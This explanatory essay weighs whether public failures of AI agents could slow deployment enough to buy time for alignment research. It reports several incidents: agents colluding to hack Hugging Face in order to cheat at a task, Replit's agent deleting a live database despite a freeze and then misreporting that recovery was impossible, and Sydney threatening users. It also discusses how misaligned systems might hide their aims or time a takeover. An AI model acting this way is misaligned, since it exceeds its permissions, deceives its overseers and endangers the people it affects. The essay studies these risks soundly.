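# Could visible AI agent failures slow deployment enough to buy time for alignment?

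## What the argument claims and what it needs to be true

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, email or a terminal, where programmers type commands. Agents sometimes make serious mistakes or do things nobody asked them to do, and some of these failures become public. Some people who work on AI risk expect public failures to make customers, investors, governments and developers more cautious, which would leave more time to learn how to make powerful AI safe. Others expect the failures to change little, or to slow only the more careful developers. The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning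 Shot" to the World*).

Slower deployment is meant to give more time to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Containment, by contrast, limits what a system can reach or do, whatever its aims. An agent with no internet access is contained in that respect but may still be badly aligned. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A delay is worth having if alignment research needs more years than the timelines allow.

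A visible agent failure is misbehaviour or serious error by an agent that outsiders learn of and attribute to the AI. Such a failure can also be a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that could persuade people that a larger danger is real. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Warning shots*, illustrates the idea with a blood test. The writer knew that a habit was unhealthy but felt fine and carried on, then changed it almost at once when a routine test at work showed high levels of fat in the blood. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that such an event might be needed for AI because current systems do so little harm, compared with what later ones might do, that many people prefer to wait for more evidence.

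### Five steps

For a failure to buy time for alignment, five things have to happen in order:

1. An agent fails, and people outside the developer notice.
2. They attribute the failure to the AI, and not to a careless user, a criminal or an ordinary software bug.
3. Customers, investors, governments or developers hold back in response.
4. Frontier capability, meaning what the most advanced models can do, arrives later than it would have.
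5. Researchers use the extra time to improve alignment.

Any of these can go wrong. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, doubts that the public would attribute the harm to AI. She imagines deaths in which AI may have played a part, but the public ends up discussing end-of-life care. Elmore writes that such events usually result in "a confused mess", because nobody can immediately see how the harm follows from the danger. She adds that audiences will worry less the next time. This is warning fatigue, in which people respond less to each new warning because no disaster followed the earlier ones.

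Even when everyone blames the AI for a failure, the developer may fix the particular fault that caused it and keep releasing products ("patch and ship"). If some developers do slow down, that may not delay frontier AI development, because customers, money or research can move to developers that don't ("displacement").

The delay is also hard to observe, since nobody can see when a capability would have arrived without the failure. Researchers can measure the pace of progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If time horizons grew more slowly after a run of accidents, the accidents could be the cause, but so could a shortage of chips.

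Because each step depends on the ones before it, their probabilities multiply:

P(failure improves alignment) = P(noticed) × P(attributed, if noticed) × P(restraint, if attributed) × P(delay, if restraint) × P(better alignment, if delay)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a bad failure has a 90% chance of reaching the public. If it does, there is an 80% chance that people blame the AI, then a 50% chance that somebody important holds back, a 40% chance that this delays the frontier, and a 50% chance that researchers turn the delay into better alignment. Multiplying these gives about a 7% chance that the failure leads to better alignment in this way. Making the failure certain to reach the public would raise that only to 8%, while doubling the chance that restraint delays the frontier would raise it to about 14%.

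Failures recur, but repeated tries are probably not independent. If they were, ten tries at 7% would succeed at least once about 53% of the time. But if restraint fails to delay the frontier because of how developers compete, it will tend to fail for the same reason next time. Suppose the last two probabilities in the example reflect doubt about lasting facts of this kind. Further accidents can then raise the first three probabilities towards 1, but the total cannot exceed 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Evidence about the later steps therefore matters more than a longer list of incidents.

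The arithmetic also treats each step as either happening or not, so it doesn't distinguish a two-week delay from a two-year one.

### Who would hold back

Customers have the least direct influence on frontier development. When they cancel or postpone AI projects, they reduce external deployment (the release of models to customers and the public) and the revenue that helps pay for the next model. Seth Herd, whose late-2025 essay *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter* imagines a near future full of bungling agents, does not expect customer reluctance to have much effect. In his scenario, most people dislike AI, but businesses adopt it anyway because their competitors do. In the discussion under the essay, he says that an agent that can do half of a job may be worth having even if it sometimes does something disastrous.

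Investors affect frontier development more directly, because developers and data-centre builders often spend investors' money long before any revenue comes in. A loss of funding would mean fewer chips and smaller training runs. But a failure would frighten investors only if it made them doubt future profits. An agent that showed great skill in doing something forbidden might even impress them.

The effect of a government rule depends heavily on what it covers, since a rule about releases doesn't restrict training and a limit on training doesn't affect existing products. Herd expects the public to press first for limits on AI for children and on AI that replaces workers. He thinks such limits could slow general AI even though they don't address the main danger, and that a restriction on AI able to learn any job would come closer to addressing it.

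Developers can act fastest, and they can act on models that nobody outside the company has seen. They can move staff to safety work, withhold a model, or declare a training pause (a temporary halt to some or all training of new models). They also have the most to lose by stopping.

Public alarm could help alignment even if it doesn't slow deployment. Herd thinks a large rise in funding for safety research is almost guaranteed, though he says it may come too late to be of much use. More funding would let researchers do more work in the same number of months, but that is not evidence that failures buy time.

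### Bad work and wrong aims

An agent's failure can be one of competence, where it pursues the task its user set but does it badly, or one of aim, where it pursues something its developers and users did not intend, possibly very well. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) collects cases that show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In one, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab connected an agent to her real email account. It began deleting messages, and she couldn't stop it until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. In another, an agent used inside Meta posted a wrong answer without approval. An employee acted on it, and staff could temporarily see sensitive data they weren't authorized to view. Posting without approval looks like a failure of aim, while getting the answer wrong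 looks like a failure of competence.

Human error can also produce a wrong aim. Kendiukhov recounts that a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward a model received in training. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the reversed reward pushed the model towards the most explicit text it could produce. The team was asleep and found out when the training run had ended.

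The distinction matters because more capable models make fewer errors of competence. A developer can respond to a bungled task by building a better model, which is the opposite of a slowdown. Herd expects the public to mistake incompetence for misalignment. He concedes that this would not help much if people followed the logic closely, since a superintelligent system would not bungle things for the same reasons. But he thinks people will stay worried after they learn to tell the two apart, because they ought to be. They may, but alarm that starts from a confusion is easier to dispel than alarm over an agent that clearly pursued the wrong goal.

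It also matters whether a failure happens in external deployment or in internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for research and engineering. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the big developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance. A boycott or a ban on releases could therefore slow external deployment while training and internal use continued as before. The public would encounter fewer accidents, but the next advance might come no later. Outsiders also learn of a failure in internal use only if it reaches somebody else's systems, the developer discloses it, or an employee leaks it.

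Herd accepts that the argument depends mainly on the gap between public and private models. He writes that if a lab finished a dangerous system while everyone else saw only clumsy ones, the public's concern would be "almost useless", apart from making the people in charge a little more careful.

### From fire alarms to buying time

In his influential essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, denied that warnings would work and argued against putting off alignment work until general AI is visibly close. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing about it. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student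 beside two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people are afraid of looking foolish. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that there would be signs of general AI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, and that people would go on disputing the signs until such a system was running.

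He also proposed a "law of continued failure", which bears directly on the restraint step. On this view, a country foolish enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number will not become sensible after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a society able to learn from the theft would mostly have avoided the mistake in the first place.

The fire-alarm claim is about whether people agree that general AI is near, and they can agree that something is dangerous without agreeing on when it will arrive. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* explicitly distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms. A typical warning shot would be an AI trying to break out of a lab, whereas a fire alarm would be a feat that everybody takes as a sign that general AI is close. People had proposed chess, Go, art and driving as such feats, and machines have since managed them without producing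 any general agreement. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about fire alarms, and a persuasive warning shot could still occur.

Contributors to LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, later argued over how likely that was. One side held that an AI capable enough to frighten people would need to be only slightly more capable to succeed at seizing power, and that an AI in that narrow range would wait before acting. The other side expected many frightening failures well short of a takeover, such as AI employees that embezzle or assistants that threaten their users. The break-ins of 2026 favour the second view. But the contributor who expected these failures also warned that developers might gradually eliminate clumsy misbehaviour until only patient, deceptive misbehaviour remained. The response would then depend on how far people were willing to generalise from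 the failures they had already seen.

The fullest defence of "buying time" is *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), by Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez. They assumed that general AI would probably arrive within 5 to 15 years and that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were then trying to lengthen timelines or make developers more concerned, and they wanted 40–60% to do so. They argued that a one-year delay gives every alignment researcher, including the few best, another year to work. They put the highest value on "end time", the time gained just before general AI arrives, when the field is largest and knows most about the systems in question. They thought that a year of research at that point, with AI assistants, might plausibly be worth five to ten ordinary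 years. If so, the date of a visible failure matters as well as its severity, and an early scare that wears off gains less valuable time.

Larsen and colleagues wanted researchers to talk to developers, demonstrate alignment problems in experiments and build tests that would catch dangerous behaviour before release, rather than wait for accidents. Their second post, *Ways to buy time*, expanded the list. In their account, developers slow down when their leaders and researchers are worried and have something concrete and feasible to do about it. A public accident can cause the worry, but it does not show developers what to do.

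Readers objected at once. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Akash had posted the proposal, a commenter called Linch gave a rough count of 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI. Linch argued that slowing the larger group would therefore be, on average, a hundred times less efficient than adding to the smaller one, so a researcher would need an enormous comparative advantage at buying time to justify switching to it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected under the original post that warnings can shorten timelines. He wrote that most people who are told how powerful and dangerous general AI will be become keener to help build it, so that they have a say in its use. His objection also applies to accidents, at least those that show an agent's power as well as its faults.

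The two ideas came together in 2026 because there was now an actual event to argue about. *Alone again* says that until that summer, one could still seriously call the risks hypothetical. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* explains that its author had long thought extinction unlikely, partly because they expected politicians and the public to crack down on AI companies once the danger was no longer just a prediction. After the Hugging Face break-in, the author still believed this and thought the break-in might be the jolt society needed, but observed that society was "still mostly not waking up".

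## The case that early failures will buy time

Seth Herd's essay *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter* plays on a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI will become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Herd imagines an earlier stage, when agents are everywhere but not very good. A child has an AI friend in her phone, and her mother complains about new AI "colleagues". People's shopping and scheduling agents are sometimes wonderfully efficient and sometimes run up bills for nonsense. The agents learn new tasks every month but still look incompetent.

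Herd's explanation is that AI will go through something like the Peter Principle, the observation that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. When one company makes money from agents in one line of work, others will try similar agents on somewhat harder work, so at any given time many agents will be working slightly beyond what they do reliably. If next year's agents are better, companies will give them harder jobs, and the agents will look about as incompetent as before.

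A reader objected that the Peter Principle depends on features of human careers that AI lacks. A model that does one job well can keep doing it indefinitely without expecting promotion, and a company can quietly withdraw a model that does badly. Herd replied that he meant expansion into new kinds of task, and that companies would often keep a bad agent. He argued that managers who have fired their staff won't want to rehire them and admit the mistake, so many will try to upgrade the agent or work around its faults. This argument is convincing for companies that have already cut staff, but less so for small trials, which a manager can end without embarrassment. Herd also expects far more alarming mistakes in real use than in testing, because agents will meet situations that testers didn't think of.

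Clumsy agents might only make people laugh. Another reader pointed out that some people already see a language model play terrible chess and conclude that all of AI is a sham. Herd expects fear instead, for two reasons. First, people readily see intentions in things that act, probably because our ancestors lost little by imagining a predator that wasn't there and a great deal by missing a real one. Second, agents visibly make plans and pursue goals, so Herd thinks people will come to see them more as strange creatures than as faulty tools.

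The other reason is that an agent with a large task has to choose intermediate goals for itself, and sometimes it will choose to hack, steal or manipulate. Those would be sensible ways to do what the user asked if the agent were skilled enough to get away with them. Herd's example is an agent that offers kickbacks to win a deal between two businesses. So although he expects people to mistake incompetence for misalignment, he also thinks incompetence will produce some real misalignment, most of it harmless.

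Herd expects opinion to shift as fast as it did on COVID between February and March 2020. That shift would bring money for alignment research and demands for regulation. It would also put social pressure on the people who decide whether to deploy a dangerous system, who would probably pick up some of the general worry from their families and friends. He is less sure of this effect, because hostility could also make developers band together and stop listening. He has little hope of a complete shutdown but thinks a slowdown, with fewer people building such systems, might improve the odds.

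*So where's this AI thing going*, a LessWrong post written after the break-ins of 2026, similarly argues that progress can slow if everyone notices what is happening and demands a safer pace. A commenter agreed that a frightening event would eventually lead to strict control of computing power, but expected it to take "something much worse than the attack against Hugging Face".

### The hostile public of *AI 2027*

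One of Herd's readers asked what evidence there was that a hostile public would slow AI down at all. The reader had in mind *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others about an American AI developer called OpenBrain. In the story, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove in July 2027, and its net approval is approaching minus 40 points by August. Development continues anyway. The White House knows how unpopular AI is but believes the US will lose to China if it stops. It placates the public with job training and unemployment insurance, and points to a booming stock market.

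Herd replied that general AI takes longer to arrive in his scenario, so the public has much more exposure to bungling agents first. Events do move quickly at the end of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain releases a cheap remote worker in July, and by September it has an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Legislators could do little in those two months. Herd conceded that alarm might come too late for regulation in his scenario too. He then claimed only that people would make the crucial decisions in a different climate of opinion and that safety research would get far more money.

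That answers only half of the objection. More time would help legislators, but one reason the officials in *AI 2027* continue is that they fear China, and a longer story would leave them just as afraid. However, *AI 2027* is a story. It shows that one can coherently imagine public hostility changing nothing, but not that this would happen. Real opinion also hasn't become that hostile. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, found that majorities in most countries still see more benefit than harm in AI, though nervousness is growing.

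### Why clumsy failures should come first

Herd's argument depends on failures that are serious enough to frighten people but still survivable. Some people doubt that such failures will happen, because they expect an AI system with its own aims to hide those aims until it is strong enough to win.

Today's systems are unlikely to manage that, because their abilities are uneven. A model can be very good at writing code that breaks into computers but poor at judging whether anyone is watching. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description. According to *So where's this AI thing going*, roughly a thousand of them secretly worked together to get onto the internet and hack another organisation so they could cheat at their task. They did little damage and failed to hide what they had done.

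Developers also retrain and replace their models frequently. If a model had aims of its own, its successor might not share them. A model that waited for the perfect moment might never get to act, so it would have a reason to act early even with poor odds.

An early failure is also more likely when many AI systems want to seize power, because the most overconfident one moves first and alerts humans to the danger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 systems each need 24 months of preparation to have a good chance of succeeding. Each makes its own estimate of the time it needs, and the estimates are spread around 24 months with a standard deviation of six months. If each system moves once its estimated time has passed, the first will move after about nine months on average, which is 15 months too early.

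The effect depends on how many independent estimates there are. With three systems instead of 100, the first would act after about 19 months on average, and by then it might do serious harm. Three could be the more realistic number, because a few developers now supply most of the world's agents, and a thousand copies of one model may all make the same misjudgement or all get it right. A cautious system might also refuse to act until it was almost certain of success. And a system that badly misjudges its chances will probably bungle the attempt too, which might reassure people even though it should worry them.

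On balance, the unevenness of current systems is a good reason to expect visible failures before a catastrophe, but a weaker reason to expect those failures to continue until people respond.

### A brake that needs no alarm

Unreliable agents might spread slowly even if nobody were afraid of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, building products, and adoption, when people decide to use those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

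One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the hospital software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from the doctor's own diagnosis. They also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave outside the laboratory.

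The same caution can slow the improvement of AI itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades because each new round of practice put people at risk, so companies could expand it only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor think agents face a milder version of this problem. A badly booked holiday is much less serious than a crash, but it still costs enough that developers can't simply let agents learn from millions of such mistakes.

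This helps the case for buying time, but less than it first appears. Agents can practise programming easily because a computer can check much of the work, so the slowdown is weakest in the skill that matters most for building better AI. This doesn't trouble Narayanan and Kapoor, because they think the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment. But slow adoption in hospitals is much less reassuring to someone who fears an unreleased model inside a developer's own data centre.

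Their argument is also in some tension with Herd's. If companies keep unreliable agents out of dangerous work, there will be fewer accidents to alarm people. Both could be right about different kinds of work, with hospitals waiting while marketing departments adopt agents quickly. But then most of the visible failures would be embarrassing and do little damage, and it is doubtful that those would change public opinion as much as Herd expects.

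### If investors lose patience

Agents that need constant supervision may also earn less than investors hoped. If investors then cut funding, progress could slow even if nobody worried about safety.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, another LessWrong post, considers what a bubble in large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would mean for alignment. It defines a bubble as a situation in which AI companies can't earn enough to justify what they have invested, which is possible even if the technology transforms the economy. One reason this might happen is that freely available models are only a few months to a year behind the best ones, which limits what the leading companies can charge. Some of the post's other warning signs, such as slow improvement outside programming, look much weaker after the progress of 2026, but the point about prices doesn't depend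 on them.

According to the post, the largest benefit of a crash would be more time to prepare, but there would also be serious drawbacks. Developers have used talk of dangerous, world-changing AI to excite investors. After a crash, people would dismiss that talk as hype, and they would probably dismiss honest warnings along with it. Funders and journalists would lose interest, and able young people would avoid the field. As a partial remedy, the post recommends presenting harm that AI already does, such as chatbots manipulating their users, as examples of the alignment problem.

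For technical alignment research, a long delay could easily outweigh a funding slump. If a crash stretched the time until general AI from six years to nine, researchers would get roughly as much done overall even if their yearly effort fell by a third. The extra years would also come at the end, when interest might have recovered and researchers would be working on more advanced systems.

But a crash might not cause a delay of that length. Most of the extra time in the post comes from assuming that language models were never going to lead to general AI, in which case that time would exist without a crash. Only the delay due to lower spending counts as time bought, and it could be modest. A commenter on the post thought that a company like Google would survive in reasonable shape and could take its pick of its failed rivals' researchers and half-built data centres.

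The loss of credibility would damage regulation more than research. A government that had watched AI companies collapse would find it hard to believe that their products could be dangerous, and would be slower to act on the next accident. Alarming failures would weaken this effect because they make AI look powerful, whereas disappointing ones make it look weak. A crash after a series of break-ins by AI agents would be less discrediting than one after a series of bungled holiday bookings, because the break-ins would still need explaining.

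### The economics of waiting

Economists have asked how fast a society should adopt a powerful technology when it doesn't yet know how harmful the technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would damage every sector using it and leave some of them unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how good the technology has become, since a more capable system does more harm when it goes wrong.

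Society learns by waiting. Call the initial probability of an eventual disaster *p*, and suppose that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a rate of λ per year. After *t* years without one, the probability has fallen to

p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman set *p* at 20% and λ at 0.05, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability that one is coming falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

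A planner who cares about everyone's welfare switches a sector to the new technology when

gain per year from switching > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × value of all that is lost if stuck

Early on, the gain from switching to the new technology is small and the chance of disaster is high, so the planner switches few sectors or none. As years pass without a disaster, the planner switches more sectors at an accelerating pace, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, a disaster costs a sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The planner waits longer with the faster-growing technology because its potential damage also grows faster, and because its long-run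 benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them.

This economy has no warning shots, because the only bad news in it is the disaster itself, but the planner's rule implies how the planner would respond to a warning shot. At the lower growth rate, the planner would have switched about 29% of sectors by year 30, when the probability of disaster has fallen to about 5%. If an accident then doubled that probability, the rule would favour the new technology in only about 7% of sectors, and the share would take roughly another ten quiet years to return to 29%.

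This model shouldn't be read as a forecast of time for alignment. In it, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so slower adoption doesn't delay more advanced versions. Waiting also reveals whether a disaster is coming without making one less likely. The model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) is closer to what people concerned about AI risk have in mind. A firm chooses how far to develop or deploy the technology, and the paper shows how to extend the model so that a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for instance through AI safety research. The paper assumes that harms are at least as hard to mitigate at larger scale. The best policy is then a cap on how fast the technology can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as news comes in. "Best" here means that the policy has the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't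 know what the firm knows or wants.

The case for waiting also depends on how society learns about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that AI yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of also doing harm of 4 in each. Using it in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. But full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner can drop it if so. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and yields another 1 in the second period. Even if the planner counts that later benefit at only 90% of its value, it adds 0.63, which brings the total expected value to 0.43 and makes early use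 worthwhile. The case for rapid use is weaker when adoption is hard to reverse. Visible agent failures mostly come to light through use, so slowing deployment would also postpone some of the warnings on which Herd relies.

All three papers describe what a planner or regulator ought to do, which can differ from what firms do in a market. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a firm follows the same rule as the planner but counts only the damage it would suffer itself, so it adopts the technology too early. By the same logic, an accident would make a firm more cautious only to the extent that the firm expected to pay for the next one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate damage was to another company's systems. The restraint such an event produces will depend a good deal on whether courts, customers or governments make the developer bear the cost.

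## The case that failures are patched, explained away or grow familiar

When an agent does damage, its developer can usually find the fault behind the failure, fix it and keep selling the product, which costs less than slowing down. People who expect visible failures to change little can accept most of Herd's scenario, including the bungling agents and the frightened public, and still think developers will handle nearly every failure this way.

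### How a failure improves the product

When a developer traces a failure to something specific, such as a missing permission check, it can fix the product or withdraw it. Adding the check might take an engineer a week, whereas withdrawing the product would give up its revenue and might send customers to a rival, so developers nearly always choose the fix. The repaired product fails less often, and customers trust it with more work.

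Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of that extra trust. Suppose an agent saves its user $10 per task and fails on 1% of tasks. It is worth using wherever a failure costs less than $1,000, because 1% of $1,000 is $10. If a patch cuts the failure rate to 0.2%, the limit rises to $5,000. Customers will start giving the agent jobs in which a mistake costs several thousand dollars, so the worst accidents become more expensive even though a smaller share of tasks fail. If total use grows more than fivefold, the number of accidents rises too. Failures can therefore keep happening during fast adoption, and may even be a sign of it.

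Patching doesn't work if the developer can't find a specific fault, or if the fix would remove what customers are paying for. For example, removing an agent's access to email would prevent it from sending embarrassing messages, but would also prevent it from answering email at all.

### Sydney, Replit and Grok

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Within days it was berating and threatening some users, who also discovered its internal code name, Sydney. Prakash (2023) reported that it told a journalist it felt "betrayed and angry". In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post reviewing the first week, the Bing team attributed the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and an answer, and allowed each user 50 turns a day.

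Microsoft kept the chatbot online and soon loosened the strict limits. Users complained, and the following week Microsoft raised the caps to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By mid-March a conversation could run to 20 turns, beyond the length at which Microsoft had said problems arose. On 1 June Microsoft raised the cap to 30, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*. By then it had also dropped the waiting list. Three months after the launch, Microsoft counted more than half a billion chats and over 100 million daily Bing users.

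Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from requests in ordinary English. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent did this despite a freeze he had declared on all changes. After the deletion, it wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, which he then recovered by hand. SaaStr, a community for software businesses that Lemkin founded, later wrote that the agent had kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr mainly blamed the agent's direct access to live data while it was still developing the app.

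Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. According to SFist (2025), he offered a refund and promised to separate test databases from live ones and make changes easier to undo. He also announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. By 1 August Replit (2025) had redesigned its database screen to make the two kinds of database easier to tell apart. Lemkin had said he would never trust Replit again. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that on 22 July, four days after announcing the deletion, he said he had gone back to it. SaaStr later described more than ten working applications he had built this way, which people had used over 750,000 times.

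On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. On 12 July the company apologised and said an update to the code around the model, live for about 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. It removed that code, and Grok was replying normally within days of the incident. xAI had still released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the posts. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

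Sydney and Grok were chatbots, not agents, but all three fixes kept the model out of the situation in which it had misbehaved. Microsoft cut conversations short, Replit put live data out of the agent's reach, and xAI removed the code that had steered Grok towards extremist posts. This is closer to containment than to alignment. It can work well, but it doesn't show what the model would do in a similar situation elsewhere. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, reports that characters resembling Sydney kept appearing in other companies' models over the next year and a half. This was probably because those models had trained on web pages about the original.

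*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI developers can't diagnose failures the way NASA's engineers could. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, the engineers understood the craft well enough to work out the probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. AI developers, on this view, retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without learning what produced it. For example, chatbots' flattery of their users was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide.

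The comparison suits Sydney better than Replit, because nobody needed to understand how Replit's agent worked to see that it shouldn't have had access to live data. A commenter under Elmore's essay was more hopeful about accidents, arguing that their main value is to give engineers detailed, real cases to study, which laboratory research can't supply. If that is right, a patched failure could help alignment without slowing anything down. But this requires someone to study the failure, and an easy patch removes much of the developer's reason to do so.

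### What the incident records show

Famous cases may not be typical. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, looked at all 1,060 complete entries submitted to the public repository AIAAIC before December 2024. The entries cover many kinds of automated system, from chatbots to facial recognition. Three researchers read the summaries, and the team then studied 200 incidents closely to identify ten types of response. The language model GPT-4 Turbo used these types to label the whole collection. In a sample that people had also labelled, it was right about the type of response 87% of the time.

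| Response | Share of the 1,060 incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11.4% |
| Fine, prosecution or other penalty | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
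| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 4.4% |

Discontinuation was the rarest response. Companies redesigned systems more than twice as often as anyone retired one. The 7.5% for law and policy overstates how often governments changed the rules, because it includes companies' own policies, such as TikTok's decision to publish its privacy policy in Dutch. Regulators and other government bodies acted in 54 of the 79 law and policy cases, or about 5% of all incidents.

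Recorded patches are also scarce, at about one incident in ten. Companies may mostly explain failures away, since a public statement was by far the most common response and often the only one. Or they may repair their products without telling anyone. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither gives much reason to expect a slowdown.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied 9,705 entries from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor. For each entry, they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract every response mentioned in one news article. It found none in 2,803 articles. The model then sorted 6,893 of the remaining entries into 32 types of response, assigning up to five types to each. To check the sorting, two people independently labelled 300 entries. The model agreed with each of them more closely than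 they agreed with each other, which is reassuring about the model but also shows that the categories leave a lot to judgement.

Depending on the database, 19.5–25.2% of the classified entries mentioned a restriction on the system, such as switching off a feature or suspending the system in one country, and 33.5–44.6% mentioned legal or regulatory action. The latter share is far above Xiao and colleagues' figure for law and policy, mainly because it includes lawsuits, arrests and official investigations as well as new rules. It is also higher because the total excludes articles that mentioned no response.

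A halt can also be brief. The technology news site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after publishing some with factual errors and phrases copied from other publishers. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 when the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored the service that spring after correcting several of the violations. Popchanovska and colleagues cite the Italian halt as an example of a restriction, but the CNET entries were not labelled as one.

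These databases depend on the press, so they miss most of what happens inside companies, including repairs, retraining and decisions to delay a product. Journalists also report promises in much the same language as completed actions. Popchanovska and colleagues used only one article per entry, often the first, so they would usually miss a response that came a month later. Some entries are wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent, but Lemkin recovered the data. The databases also contain many incidents that don't involve agents, and neither study measured how long restrictions lasted or whether the next model arrived later. The databases are therefore decent evidence that withdrawal is rare, but they provide almost no evidence about delay at the frontier.

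### Why an alarming event may not persuade anyone

Some failures may be too serious to patch quickly but could still leave people's opinions unchanged. Gwern argues that calling a failure a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from it. They observe only that a system misbehaved and no catastrophe followed. Some will conclude that they narrowly escaped one, and others that the danger was exaggerated. A promise to worry about AI after a warning shot therefore doesn't commit anyone to changing their mind after any particular event.

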